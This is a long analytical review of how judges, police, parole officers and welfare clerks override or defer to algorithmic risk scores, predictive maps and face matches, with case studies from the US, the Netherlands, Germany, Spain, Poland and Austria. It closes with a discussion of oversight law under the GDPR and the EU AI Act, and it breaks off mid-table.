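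The tool may also have ranked people badly. In the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The tool did change decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent, mostly replaced by cash bail of $500 or less. But the rate of new crime was almost the same with the tool (28 percent) as without it (27 percent), and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

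Danser and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the choice of bail seldom affects defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would, for example, misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect tool could have prevented little misconduct by improving these decisions. They call both explanations their best guesses.

The trial provides little evidence on whether some judges override better than others. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a single judge, so their results could reflect one person's habits. If Dane County had a judge like the best 10 percent in the mid-Atlantic city, an average would not reveal it. The same official also decided cases with and without the tool, and may have learned from it what to look for in cases without it, which would make its effect look smaller. Ben-Michael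 and colleagues used interim data and call their results an illustration of the method, although the final report also found no improvement. Without waiting for that report, the county decided to give officials the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Overrides in parole supervision

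Parole officers' overrides are hard to evaluate for a different reason. People on parole are already free, so researchers can see any new arrest, but they can't see how the same person would have behaved under closer or looser supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were close to a cut-off between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, the chance of a new arrest within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when they followed the recommendation. When they chose looser supervision, the chance was not clearly different.

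The difference would be encouraging evidence for officers' judgement if the overrides had caused it, but the study can't establish that, because it compares people whose officers chose to override the tool with people whose officers didn't. A score near a cut-off doesn't make that choice arbitrary, even though it makes the tool's recommendation somewhat arbitrary. People under stricter supervision were slightly older, had served longer sentences and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime, so they may have been less likely to be arrested in any case.

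Assamidanov and Powell argue that the bias should go in the opposite direction, because officers are stricter with people they think are dangerous, and these people did have more violent convictions. That is possible, but the study provides no way to tell which bias was larger. The paper says that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, so a stronger analysis would compare officers who often override with those who rarely do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges.

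### Whether to allow overrides

Even if most judges override badly, a court should not necessarily forbid overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, the case for a ban is fairly strong. The tool recommended releasing about 84 percent of defendants, and judges released 83 percent, so a ban would have left the number of people in jail about the same. The researchers estimate that misconduct among released people would have fallen from 15.9 to 13.8 percent. In Dane County, a ban would have raised the use of cash bail from about a quarter of cases to more than a third, based on a tool that barely distinguished between defendants. To justify making a tool's recommendations binding, a court would need to know how well the tool ranks people and whether the court agrees with the cut-off.

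A ban would also prevent good overrides. The 90 percent is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who does worse than the tool on average will still sometimes notice something important that it missed. Average results over thousands of ordinary cases are weak evidence about rare ones, such as a defendant whose file contains another man's convictions. Staff who can't override the tool openly may also do so indirectly, as the Virginia officers did when they changed their answers.

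Letting only the best judges override would be attractive, but they are hard to identify. Past results help, but estimates for individual judges are noisy even after three years of cases, and no personal trait is a reliable guide. A court could more easily restrict the reasons for overrides than choose who makes them. For instance, it might bar judges from detaining someone merely for lacking a telephone number but still let them act on a credible threat to a victim. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the tool are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. They can't tell whether such training would help low-skill judges, because they only observed how judges differed.

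## How police officers act on predictions and matches

It is often harder to tell whether a police officer has overridden a tool than whether a bail judge has. A judge must either release or detain each defendant, so researchers can compare her decision with the tool's recommendation. A patrol officer who hears that a block has a high risk of burglary can drive through it, question people there, or answer a call somewhere else. The prediction covers only where a crime is likely, so the officer has to decide which of these to do.

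*Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a UK case study, distinguishes predictions about places from predictions about people. Predictions about people estimate a particular person's risk of offending from their earlier offences or other facts about them. A face match usually concerns a past crime and gives police a possible suspect.

### From a crime report to a coloured square

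The Dutch police built their own place-prediction tool, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), and began using it at local stations around 2015. Its developers divided the country into small squares and collected three years of records for each one. The model uses 47 variables, of which 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 describe the population, such as the average house price. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an event, to calculate how likely a crime is in each square over the following days. Squares above a threshold appear on a map, in darker colours for higher probabilities.

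Officers influence this map before they see it because they write many of the records it is based on. Dutch patrol officers dislike writing reports, which can take hours, and find ways to avoid it. One officer said the radio stayed very quiet when the control room asked for help with a bicycle theft at the end of a night shift. When a first-time shoplifter had taken only a drink and a chocolate bar, officers tried to persuade the shop to settle for a fine and a ban, partly to keep the person out of the database. Another officer could not file a case as trespassing because the man had been asleep on a railway platform. A senior colleague suggested changing the location to the station's waiting area, and the software then accepted the label.

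These habits probably matter little for burglary and car theft, which victims often report themselves. They matter more for minor offences that enter the records only if an officer decides to write them down.

### The staff who turned predictions into advice

Police managers rarely looked at the CAS map. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman found that predictive policing created a new role, the intelligence officer, as an intermediary between the software and the police. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by the same researchers, follows these officers over 31 months of fieldwork. Most had previously searched databases on behalf of colleagues, a low-status back-office job.

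At first they passed every prediction on because they were afraid to leave out one that might come true. Each week they clicked through 42 time slots for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed the results into a list. Managers found the lists too long and did not know why any place was on them. One manager said that he and his colleagues were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

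The intelligence officers then tried to explain the predictions. They asked neighbourhood police about a marked area's locks, street lighting, parking and residents. They also asked the data scientists what made a square turn red, and whether last week's crimes counted for more than last year's. They learned much more about the areas than about the model. One intelligence officer admitted that he still had to guess why a square was red before finding a recommendation to suit it.

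Eventually the intelligence officers began replacing predictions with their own judgements. One no longer trusted CAS's predictions about public nuisance and preferred what he found in the police databases. By then the officers had become influential, and one said that managers always followed their recommendations in meetings. A manager who accepted every recommendation might therefore seem to be relying heavily on the algorithm, although some of the advice no longer came from it.

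The researchers attribute this change to the opacity of machine learning, which is probably only part of the explanation. A logistic regression gives each variable a weight, so the developers could in principle have listed the variables that contributed most to a red square. One intelligence officer said that even the top three variables would help. But the data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and thought the officers needed only the maps. Such a list would still not have fully met the managers' needs, since "several recent burglaries nearby" doesn't explain why burglars chose the area.

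The fieldwork does not show whether the replacements were better than the predictions. Intelligence officers who spoke to local police had private information. But someone who has to explain a red square can nearly always find a plausible reason, such as poor locks or a drug user nearby, even if it had nothing to do with the prediction.

### Similar maps in Berlin and Amsterdam

Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared the use of CAS in Amsterdam with the use of KrimPro, a similar system, in Berlin. According to Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French summary of their 2021 article, KrimPro divides Berlin into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and estimates the risk of burglary in each one every day. A square marked as high risk stays marked for three days. Headquarters sends the maps to local stations as PDF files.

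Local staff in Berlin had received no training in the system and saw it as a black box, but felt strong pressure to follow it because managers checked whether they complied. Managers in Amsterdam also insisted that staff use the system, but did not monitor compliance in this way. Intelligence specialists there could choose which crimes to display, and were expected to add their own knowledge before the results reached patrol officers in weekly reports and daily briefings. Most interviewees thought CAS could help them, though a minority of the specialists saw no value in it.

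Meijer and his colleagues argue that each police force fitted the technology into the way it already worked. Berlin used its system to strengthen existing controls, which they call an "algorithmic cage", while Amsterdam used its system to support professional judgement, which they call an "algorithmic colleague". The two systems were similar enough to make this persuasive, but with only two forces it is hard to know which difference between them mattered most. Amsterdam, for example, had staff to interpret the map, whereas Berlin's local stations received the finished map as a file.

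The labels may also make Amsterdam's approach sound better than the evidence allows. The comparison covers how people worked and what they thought of the systems, not whether either city prevented more burglaries. A system treated as a colleague may contribute little if its advice can be quietly replaced, as happened at the station Waardenburg studied.

### What patrols did in Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing, from June to December 2012. The study is old and its model fairly simple, but it recorded what officers did with the predictions in unusual detail. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) draws on interviews, focus groups, five ride-alongs and police data.

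The department matched six police districts in pairs and randomly chose one district from each pair to receive predictions. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month for every square 400 feet wide, roughly a city block. Squares with a chance of 40 to 60 percent were orange on the map, and those above 60 percent were red. The other three districts used conventional maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial tested whether the predictions were more useful than conventional maps.

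The colours overstated the danger. When analysts checked the model against the second half of 2011, a crime had occurred within the month in only 25 percent of the squares it marked as high risk. An officer who took red to mean that a crime was more likely than not on that block would usually have been wrong. The figure rose to 68 percent when the analysts also counted crimes within 400 feet.

The department planned monthly meetings to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares. The meetings never took place, and the two police commands that received predictions used them quite differently.

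| | Command 1 | Command 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with predictions | 2 | 1 |
| Patrols | Two cars with two officers each, excused from routine calls | Two cars with one officer each, also answering calls |
| Supervision | One supervisor for about 5 officers | One supervisor for about 12 officers |
| Main targets | Minor violations by people with serious records, and people with warrants | Drugs, truancy and people with warrants |
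| Choice of tactics | A common strategy, with a lieutenant and analysts choosing the squares | Officers decided case by case |
| Officer hours per district | 2,031 | 1,172 |

In Command 1, officers stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, and looked up their names. Someone with significant earlier convictions could be arrested for the violation, while others got a polite warning and a question about property crime in the area. Two friends walking in the road together could be treated very differently. The officers were on the street because of the forecast, but they and their commander had decided whom to stop.

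These patrols also changed how officers investigated. After a theft in a marked square, they had time to question neighbours and could call a detective at once if they found a lead. Officers said that on normal shifts they had to leave for the next call, and the case was essentially cold when it reached a detective with a full caseload.

Over the whole trial, RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. In the first four months, however, monthly property crime in Command 1's districts fell by a statistically significant average of 35 percent relative to their control districts. Command 2 had no significant change. Monthly hours of effort fell by more than 60 percent between the start and end of the trial. In the last three months, crime in the districts with predictions rose compared with the controls, though not significantly.

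Both commands had the same kind of map, so the map alone can't explain why their results differed. Command 1's extra hours, closer supervision or detective work might have reduced crime just as much with an ordinary map, so the difference doesn't show that the predictions worked where officers used them properly. RAND also warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few districts. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing research, rates the trial as rigorous and records no evidence of an effect.

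The predictions may also have contained little that officers didn't already know. The marked squares changed so little that analysts needed to run the model only once a month. After a few months, the analysts started adding recent crimes, emergency calls and police stops to the map at officers' request, which made it more like the maps in the control districts. The department had chosen this model over an alternative partly because it marked some overlooked blocks as well as familiar trouble spots. A forecast had most to add in those overlooked blocks, but officers may also have been least inclined to believe it there. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, Dutch officers trusted advice less when it contradicted their own judgement.

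In a larger trial in Philadelphia, published in 2021, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to different approaches. Officers in some districts were only told about the predicted areas, while other districts dedicated a marked or unmarked car to those areas. Property crime was about 31 percent lower than expected with marked cars, but these small areas had so few crimes that the result was not statistically significant. The other approaches had no meaningful benefit. If the marked cars did reduce crime, simply telling busy officers about a prediction is unlikely to have the same effect.

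### How patrols shape the next prediction

When officers patrol a marked square, they may record offences there that nobody would otherwise have noticed. If those records go into the model, the square can look more dangerous the following month, an effect researchers call a feedback loop.

In an invented example, two blocks have the same amount of drug dealing, and police record one offence for every 10 hours they spend on either block. Last month, by chance, they recorded six offences on the first block and four on the second. If the department now sends all of its 100 patrol hours to the first block, it will record ten more offences there and none on the second, which widens the gap. If it instead divides the hours in proportion to past records, it will record six offences on the first block and four on the second. The first block's share of recorded offences will stay at 60% for as long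 as the department does this, because the number of offences recorded on each block depends on the hours police spend there.

Burglary is different because most of the records come from victims' reports. If residents of the second block keep reporting burglaries, those reports will enter the model's data even if no patrol goes there. The strength of the loop therefore depends on which records a model uses and who creates them.

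Shreveport's model used seven inputs:

- property crime in the previous six months
- property crime in the previous 14 days
- property crime in the same month of the previous year
- emergency calls about disorderly conduct
- vandalism
- juvenile arrests
- whether people on probation or parole lived in the square

RAND partly answers concerns about discrimination by noting that these inputs cover only crime and disorder and include no demographic or economic information. Calls and reported thefts come mainly from the public, but juvenile arrests depend on where officers go and whom they choose to arrest. Command 2 told its officers to look for truants in the marked squares. If that led to more arrests of young people there, those arrests would have counted as a sign of future burglary in the next forecast. An officer who sent the same teenagers back to school without arresting them would have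 added nothing to the arrest data.

Nobody measured whether this happened in Shreveport. The marked squares were very stable, which could be due to a feedback loop or to some blocks having more property crime for years. Seven months is too short to tell these explanations apart.

Police action can also make a correct forecast look wrong. If patrols deter burglars, a correctly marked square will have few burglaries. Burglars might also move to an unmarked block. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which paid for the trial, notes that criminals' response to police action could change the accuracy of forecasts. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail, since nobody can see how much crime a patrolled block would have had without the patrol.

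An agency could learn more by leaving some randomly chosen marked squares without extra patrols and sending some patrols to unmarked ones. It could also avoid training the model on records that depend heavily on officers' choices, such as arrest records. But residents of a high-risk block may object to being used as a comparison group, and a model trained without arrest data would miss offences that the public seldom reports.

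### Resistance to being watched

Some officers resist predictive tools. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin drew on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, and found similar resistance in both. The two main forms were foot-dragging, which means using a tool slowly, minimally or not at all, and data obfuscation, which means making the data an organisation collects less complete or harder to interpret.

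Brayne and Christin trace the resentment to staff's fears that the tools will devalue their skills and that managers will use the technology to watch them. The second fear is easy to understand in policing. Once a department has marked a square on the map for patrol and can track its cars, a sergeant can use the same information to check how long each officer spent there and whether anyone took too long a break.

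This helps to explain why reactions differ between agencies. Caseworkers in Douglas County did not see their new risk score as a threat, and the procedure there left the decision with their team. Berlin's local police worked under much closer checks on compliance. Deskilling and surveillance probably do not explain every missing record, though. The Dutch officers who avoided bicycle thefts mostly wanted to save themselves hours of typing, and they might have avoided these cases even without a predictive system.

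Resistance can also harm the public. Dutch officers use a button on their radios to tell the control room whether they are available, and some signalled that they were busy when they were just driving around. During one patrol, the control room called for help because several men were pushing a screaming girl into a car. At first nobody responded. Two officers were close by, but their radio status was "unavailable", and by the time they changed it they had driven past. One of them later said that they could have prevented it.

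Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where staff are less accountable for it. Virginia's pretrial officers also used discretion less visibly when they changed interview answers instead of recording an override. In policing, an intelligence officer might drop a prediction from a briefing, or a patrol officer might decide not to write a report. A rule requiring officers to visit every marked square would not control either decision.

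### Names on a list

A prediction about a person can leave officers just as unsure what to do as a prediction about a block. In 2013 the Chicago police tried out a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model ranked as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The department passed the names to local commanders for preventive action but gave them little guidance on what to do.

In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, who also evaluated the Shreveport trial, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They reported that those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. They suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings.

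If so, officers had treated a warning that someone might be shot as a reason to suspect him of shooting somebody else. The comparison was not randomised, so people on the list may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. But the finding is consistent with the lack of instructions. A commander who receives a name without a programme of support will probably investigate and arrest, as the police already do.

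In Spain, after a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers a standard set of questions, and the VioGén software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but under the version in use until 2025 they could not lower it. In a 2022 audit, the research organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95 percent of cases.

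Like the matching rates in the two invented hotline offices, the 95 percent figure does not measure the software's influence. Officers also supply the answers, so an officer who is worried about a woman can influence the risk level before the software calculates it. The rule against lowering the level makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than protecting someone unnecessarily, but it prevents officers from correcting a score that is too high, and police time spent on that case is unavailable for others. The figure describes the version before VioGén 2, which Spain introduced in January 2025.

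### Face matches and arrests

Face recognition software usually returns the most similar faces it can find, even if the right person isn't in the database. Police departments therefore commonly describe a match as a lead that officers must corroborate before making an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. Investigators then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. Williams was innocent, and spent about 30 hours in custody.

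The police had two pieces of evidence, the face match and an identification that depended on it. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the photographs with that video was likely to choose him too. Independent evidence could have included his phone's location, a stolen watch in his possession or a witness who knew the thief. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

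Officers do not always follow such a rule. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on 23 American police departments that had detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The problem was therefore not confined to Detroit, but the figures don't show how often officers skip the check, because the newspaper was looking for failures and counted departments.

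Officers also have less chance to notice a mistake in a face match than in many other predictions. A caseworker who doubts a risk score can compare it with what she knows about the family, but a detective with a blurred image may know nothing about the suspect except that he resembles the person in it. Looking at the two faces again repeats the comparison the software has already made. A supervisor could ask the detective to write down the evidence other than the match, and refuse to seek a warrant if there is none.

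## Why staff seldom override in some agencies, and what oversight laws assume

In many agencies, staff can accept a tool's result with a click but must explain a rejection in writing. Polish job centres worked this way from 2014 to 2019, and their staff rarely rejected a result. Other rules require extra work from staff who act on a result, as when a detective with a face match must write down independent evidence before seeking a warrant.

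### Poland's three profiles

Poland's labour ministry gave job centres software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender and disability, were already in the register. A clerk entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and the software rated people with higher totals as harder to employ.

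| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement and, if the job centre saw good reason, some other services |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| III | 33% | Special programmes, which few job centres could offer |

Clerks made the final decision and could reject the software's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, they did so in just under 1 percent of cases. Later figures were higher but still below 4 percent.

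Clerks accepted many of the tool's results even though job centres were critical of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They trace this reluctance to unclear policy, electronic surveillance, local managers, working conditions and differences between individual clerks.

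### What an override cost the clerk

The most direct deterrent was time, because a clerk had to give a reason for changing a profile but not for accepting one. In a hypothetical example, a clerk interviews 16 people a day and disagrees with the software about four of them. If each written reason takes her 15 minutes, changing all four profiles takes an hour, while other people wait to be interviewed.

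AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Managers can find overrides easily because the software records them, but they have to read the file to find a wrongly accepted profile. A clerk who accepts a bad result can also blame the computer, much as Albright's judges could share the blame for a release with the legislature.

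The benefit of an override was often small because places were scarce. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people got any kind of training, subsidised job or similar help. Moving someone from profile III to profile II allowed that person to apply for a place but did not guarantee one. If one in eight of the people a clerk moved got a place, she would spend two hours writing reasons for each person who got one. Without the override, that place would probably have gone to someone else.

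It was also hard for a clerk to show that the software had made a mistake. The law required only that help should suit the person's needs. The ministry had chosen the formula's weights and cut-offs to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others, and it later changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent. The actual shares were quite different, as the table shows. Nobody had estimated how likely people were to find work, so later events could not prove a profile wrong. The ministry also kept the scoring secret until a court ruled that the public was entitled to see it.

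The official override rate understates how often clerks altered profiles, though nobody knows by how much. HIIG describes job centres where the computer effectively decided, others where the profile was one part of a wider assessment, and others where clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks could make these adjustments through the answers they entered, as some Virginia pretrial officers did, and the software would then record that they had accepted its result.

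A person placed in the wrong profile had little chance of getting it corrected. The labour minister's regulation on profiling, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), allowed a job centre to set a new profile if the person's circumstances changed during their action plan, and required it to reconsider the profile if the plan failed to get them into work. Neither rule helped someone whose profile had been wrong from the start. The human rights commissioner complained to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal that the law provided no adequate way to appeal. In 2018 the Tribunal found the system unconstitutional because the minister, rather than parliament, had decided what personal data the system could use. The government abolished profiling the following year.

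### Austria's tool and its advisers

Austria's employment service designed a statistical model that used records of earlier jobseekers to predict each new person's chances of working. Someone with more than a 66 percent chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months went into the high group. Someone with less than a 25 percent chance of working 180 days in the next two years went into the low group. The service planned to concentrate its more expensive help on everyone in between.

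Austria's score was at least a prediction that later records could test. But an adviser would see only her own clients, and if one with a 20 percent chance found a job, that wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. Doris Allhutter and colleagues, who studied the plans in 2020, warned that advisers would have little room to reject a score. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority stopped the national launch planned for January 2021, partly because it feared that advisers would routinely adopt the results. Austria therefore has no override rate from normal use to compare with Poland's.

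### Saving an override for a better case

A clerk who has time to write reasons for only a few overrides each week has to choose which cases to override. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler model this choice mathematically. A worker sees *T* cases one after another and may override the standard recommendation in at most *K* of them. The limit could come from a rule, such as Virginia's 15 percent cap, from a shortage of beds, or from managers' limited patience.

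The motivating example comes from homelessness services. Two households need the same place in transitional housing, which is scarce and offers more support than an emergency shelter. The standard rule gives the place to the household in greater need. The worker can override the rule and give the place to the other household if that household would benefit more. The gain from the override is the difference between the two households' benefits. If need is unrelated to benefit, the needier household will also benefit more about half the time, and in those cases an override gains nothing.

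The best policy is to override only if the gain is larger than the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose a worker has one override and two cases left, and that half of all cases offer no gain while the others offer 10 on average. Saving the override for the second case is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so she should use it in the first case for a gain of 7 but not for a gain of 4. In the second case she should override for any gain, because an unused override is worth nothing afterwards.

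The threshold rises when more cases are still to come. Suppose that a quarter of cases offer a gain of 4, another quarter offer 16, and half still offer nothing, so the average gain where there is one is still 10. A worker with one override and three cases left does better to use it on the first only if the gain exceeds what the override would be worth over the last two. Three-quarters of the time, the second case offers nothing or 4, and she does better to keep the override for the last case, where it is worth 5 on average. In the remaining quarter she uses it on the second case and gains 16. The average is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 16 = 7.75, so her threshold is 7.75 with three cases left, compared with 5 with two left.

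Waiting is most valuable when a few cases offer very large gains. The two invented offices below each have two cases and one override. In both offices, half of the cases offer no gain and the rest offer an average gain of 10, so the threshold in the first case is 5.

| | Office with even gains | Office with rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, where there are any | Always 10 | 2 in nine cases out of ten, 82 in the tenth |
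| Chance that the best worker overrides in the first case | 50% | 5% |
| Average gain if she uses the override at the first opportunity | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average gain if she follows the threshold | 7.5 | 8.85 |

In the office with even gains, no opportunity is worth more than 10, so the worker loses nothing by using the override right away. In the other office, most opportunities are worth only 2, and a worker who used the override on one of them would have none left for a family in serious danger, so a low override rate there could reflect good judgement.

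Multiplying every gain by the same factor does not change which cases a worker overrides. If every gain doubles, for example, the threshold doubles too. Pokharel and his co-authors prove that this holds for any number of cases and overrides, under fairly general assumptions about how gains vary. The override rate depends instead on whether gains are mostly similar or occasionally very large. In their simulations with 20 cases and five overrides, workers used overrides at a nearly constant rate when gains were similar, but when a few gains were very large, they saved most overrides for the end.

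The model simplifies by assuming that the worker can see exactly how much each override would gain, that her own judgement is never wrong, and that she has a fixed number of overrides. Polish clerks had no fixed number, but every override took time and caused them worry. A worker with a fixed number should use any that remain on small gains before the period ends, while a worker who finds every override slow and worrying will ignore small gains indefinitely. Poland's override rate of about 1 percent looks more like the result of that burden than of clerks saving overrides for larger gains, although the published figures aren't enough to settle this.

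### Homelessness placements in St. Louis

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing between 2008 and 2014. These caseworkers relied on professional judgement and had no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the usual practice afterwards by training a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these overrides may be cases where the tree mispredicted what caseworkers normally did.

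The clearest pattern was that caseworkers were less likely to send people to a shelter who would have been assigned to transitional housing under the tree when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, freeing places there. An increase of one standard deviation in these departures (about four) went with 19 percent lower odds of such a placement, while an increase of one standard deviation in departures from shelters (nearly six) went with 16 percent higher odds. Caseworkers also moved people up to transitional housing slightly more often when places there opened, but this result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

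This pattern fits the model, in which overriding has less of a downside when places are plentiful. It would also fit almost any account of scarcity, and the researchers treat it only as a check that the model is consistent with the data. It helps explain the Polish clerks' behaviour, because a worker has more reason to argue for someone when a place is available.

Overrides were also more common at the start of the week and the financial year. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the US government's financial year starts. The model predicts this early use when households' gains are fairly similar. But households that have waited all weekend may be in worse condition by Monday, so more cases would need unusual treatment even if no worker was rationing overrides. The researchers accept that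 their data can't separate these explanations, and they call the calendar results descriptive. They didn't directly measure how much any household gained, so the study doesn't show whether the overrides were good.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without human review, some require that staff be able to override a tool, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people usually can't do the job these policies give them. They are poor at telling which outputs are wrong, they follow some bad advice, and they often make decisions worse when they override good advice. Explanations and training have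 not reliably fixed this.

He also argues that promising a person will check every result lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the company that built it can blame the person who approved the result. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, cites Green's survey for the point that a reviewer may legitimise the tool's output instead of correcting it. Polish clerks were in this position, formally responsible for profiles that came from a formula they had not chosen and, at first, could not see.

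Field evidence on Green's claim about ability is mixed. The finding that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the tool supports him, but evidence from child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, counts against him. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score, staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 9 percent, and would have been 20 percent if staff had followed the algorithm alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, but staff clearly did more than approve the tool's output.

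The Polish research suggests instead that oversight often fails because of how agencies organise it. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the profiling algorithm, notes that earlier work concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology also affect whether caseworkers can supervise a tool. Many Polish staff could see that the system was poor but still let its results stand. Teaching them about automation bias would not have helped, but more time and a supervisor who welcomed disagreement might have.

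This reply weakens Green's explanation more than his conclusion. If oversight works only when staff have enough time, good information and supportive managers, a policy that requires oversight without providing these will still fail. Agencies often buy such tools to save staff time, which makes it hard to give staff more time to check the results.

Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse permission. Poland's ministry ran a pilot in 24 job centres in 2013, but used the data to adjust the formula until it produced the desired shares. Under Green's proposal, the ministry would have had to defend those shares in public and test whether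 clerks corrected bad profiles.

Such a test would not be hard to design. An agency could put 100 files with known mistakes among the ordinary ones in a pilot. If clerks corrected only 30, it would be clear that most mistakes would get through. Clerks would probably catch even fewer in their normal work, because in a pilot they tend to have more time and know that somebody is watching. A review before adoption could also become a formality like the oversight it replaces, or block a tool that is imperfect but better than unaided staff. Green's proposal would therefore work best if the agency also had to report how staff were deciding without the tool, and repeat the test after the launch.

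### Article 22 and decisive scores

European data protection law gives agencies a strong reason to keep a person involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

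An agency can avoid Article 22's restrictions if a person makes the decision. However, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation can't escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. According to the consultation, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

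In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made the restrictions harder to avoid. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had made the decision, and the applicant would lose her protection.

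The judgment concerned a private lender, but public agencies also use scores that one body calculates and another applies. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court relied on the judgment in the dispute over the employment tool. A lower court had lifted the authority's ban because advisers would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back, because the advisers' formal right to decide did not settle how far the scores would determine what they did.

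Courts may struggle to measure how strongly staff draw on a score, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show how often the tool changed a decision, as in the example of the two invented hotline offices. Poland's figures alone would make it seem that clerks relied on the tool almost completely, even though some had chosen the answers to get the profile they wanted.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is more specific about the people who oversee a system. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for deciding who can receive essential public benefits, for policing and for assisting judges. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the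 system. Article 26 requires agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Poland shows which of these duties would make a difference to a clerk and which would not.

| Duty | Likely effect on a clerk in Poland's position |
|---|---|
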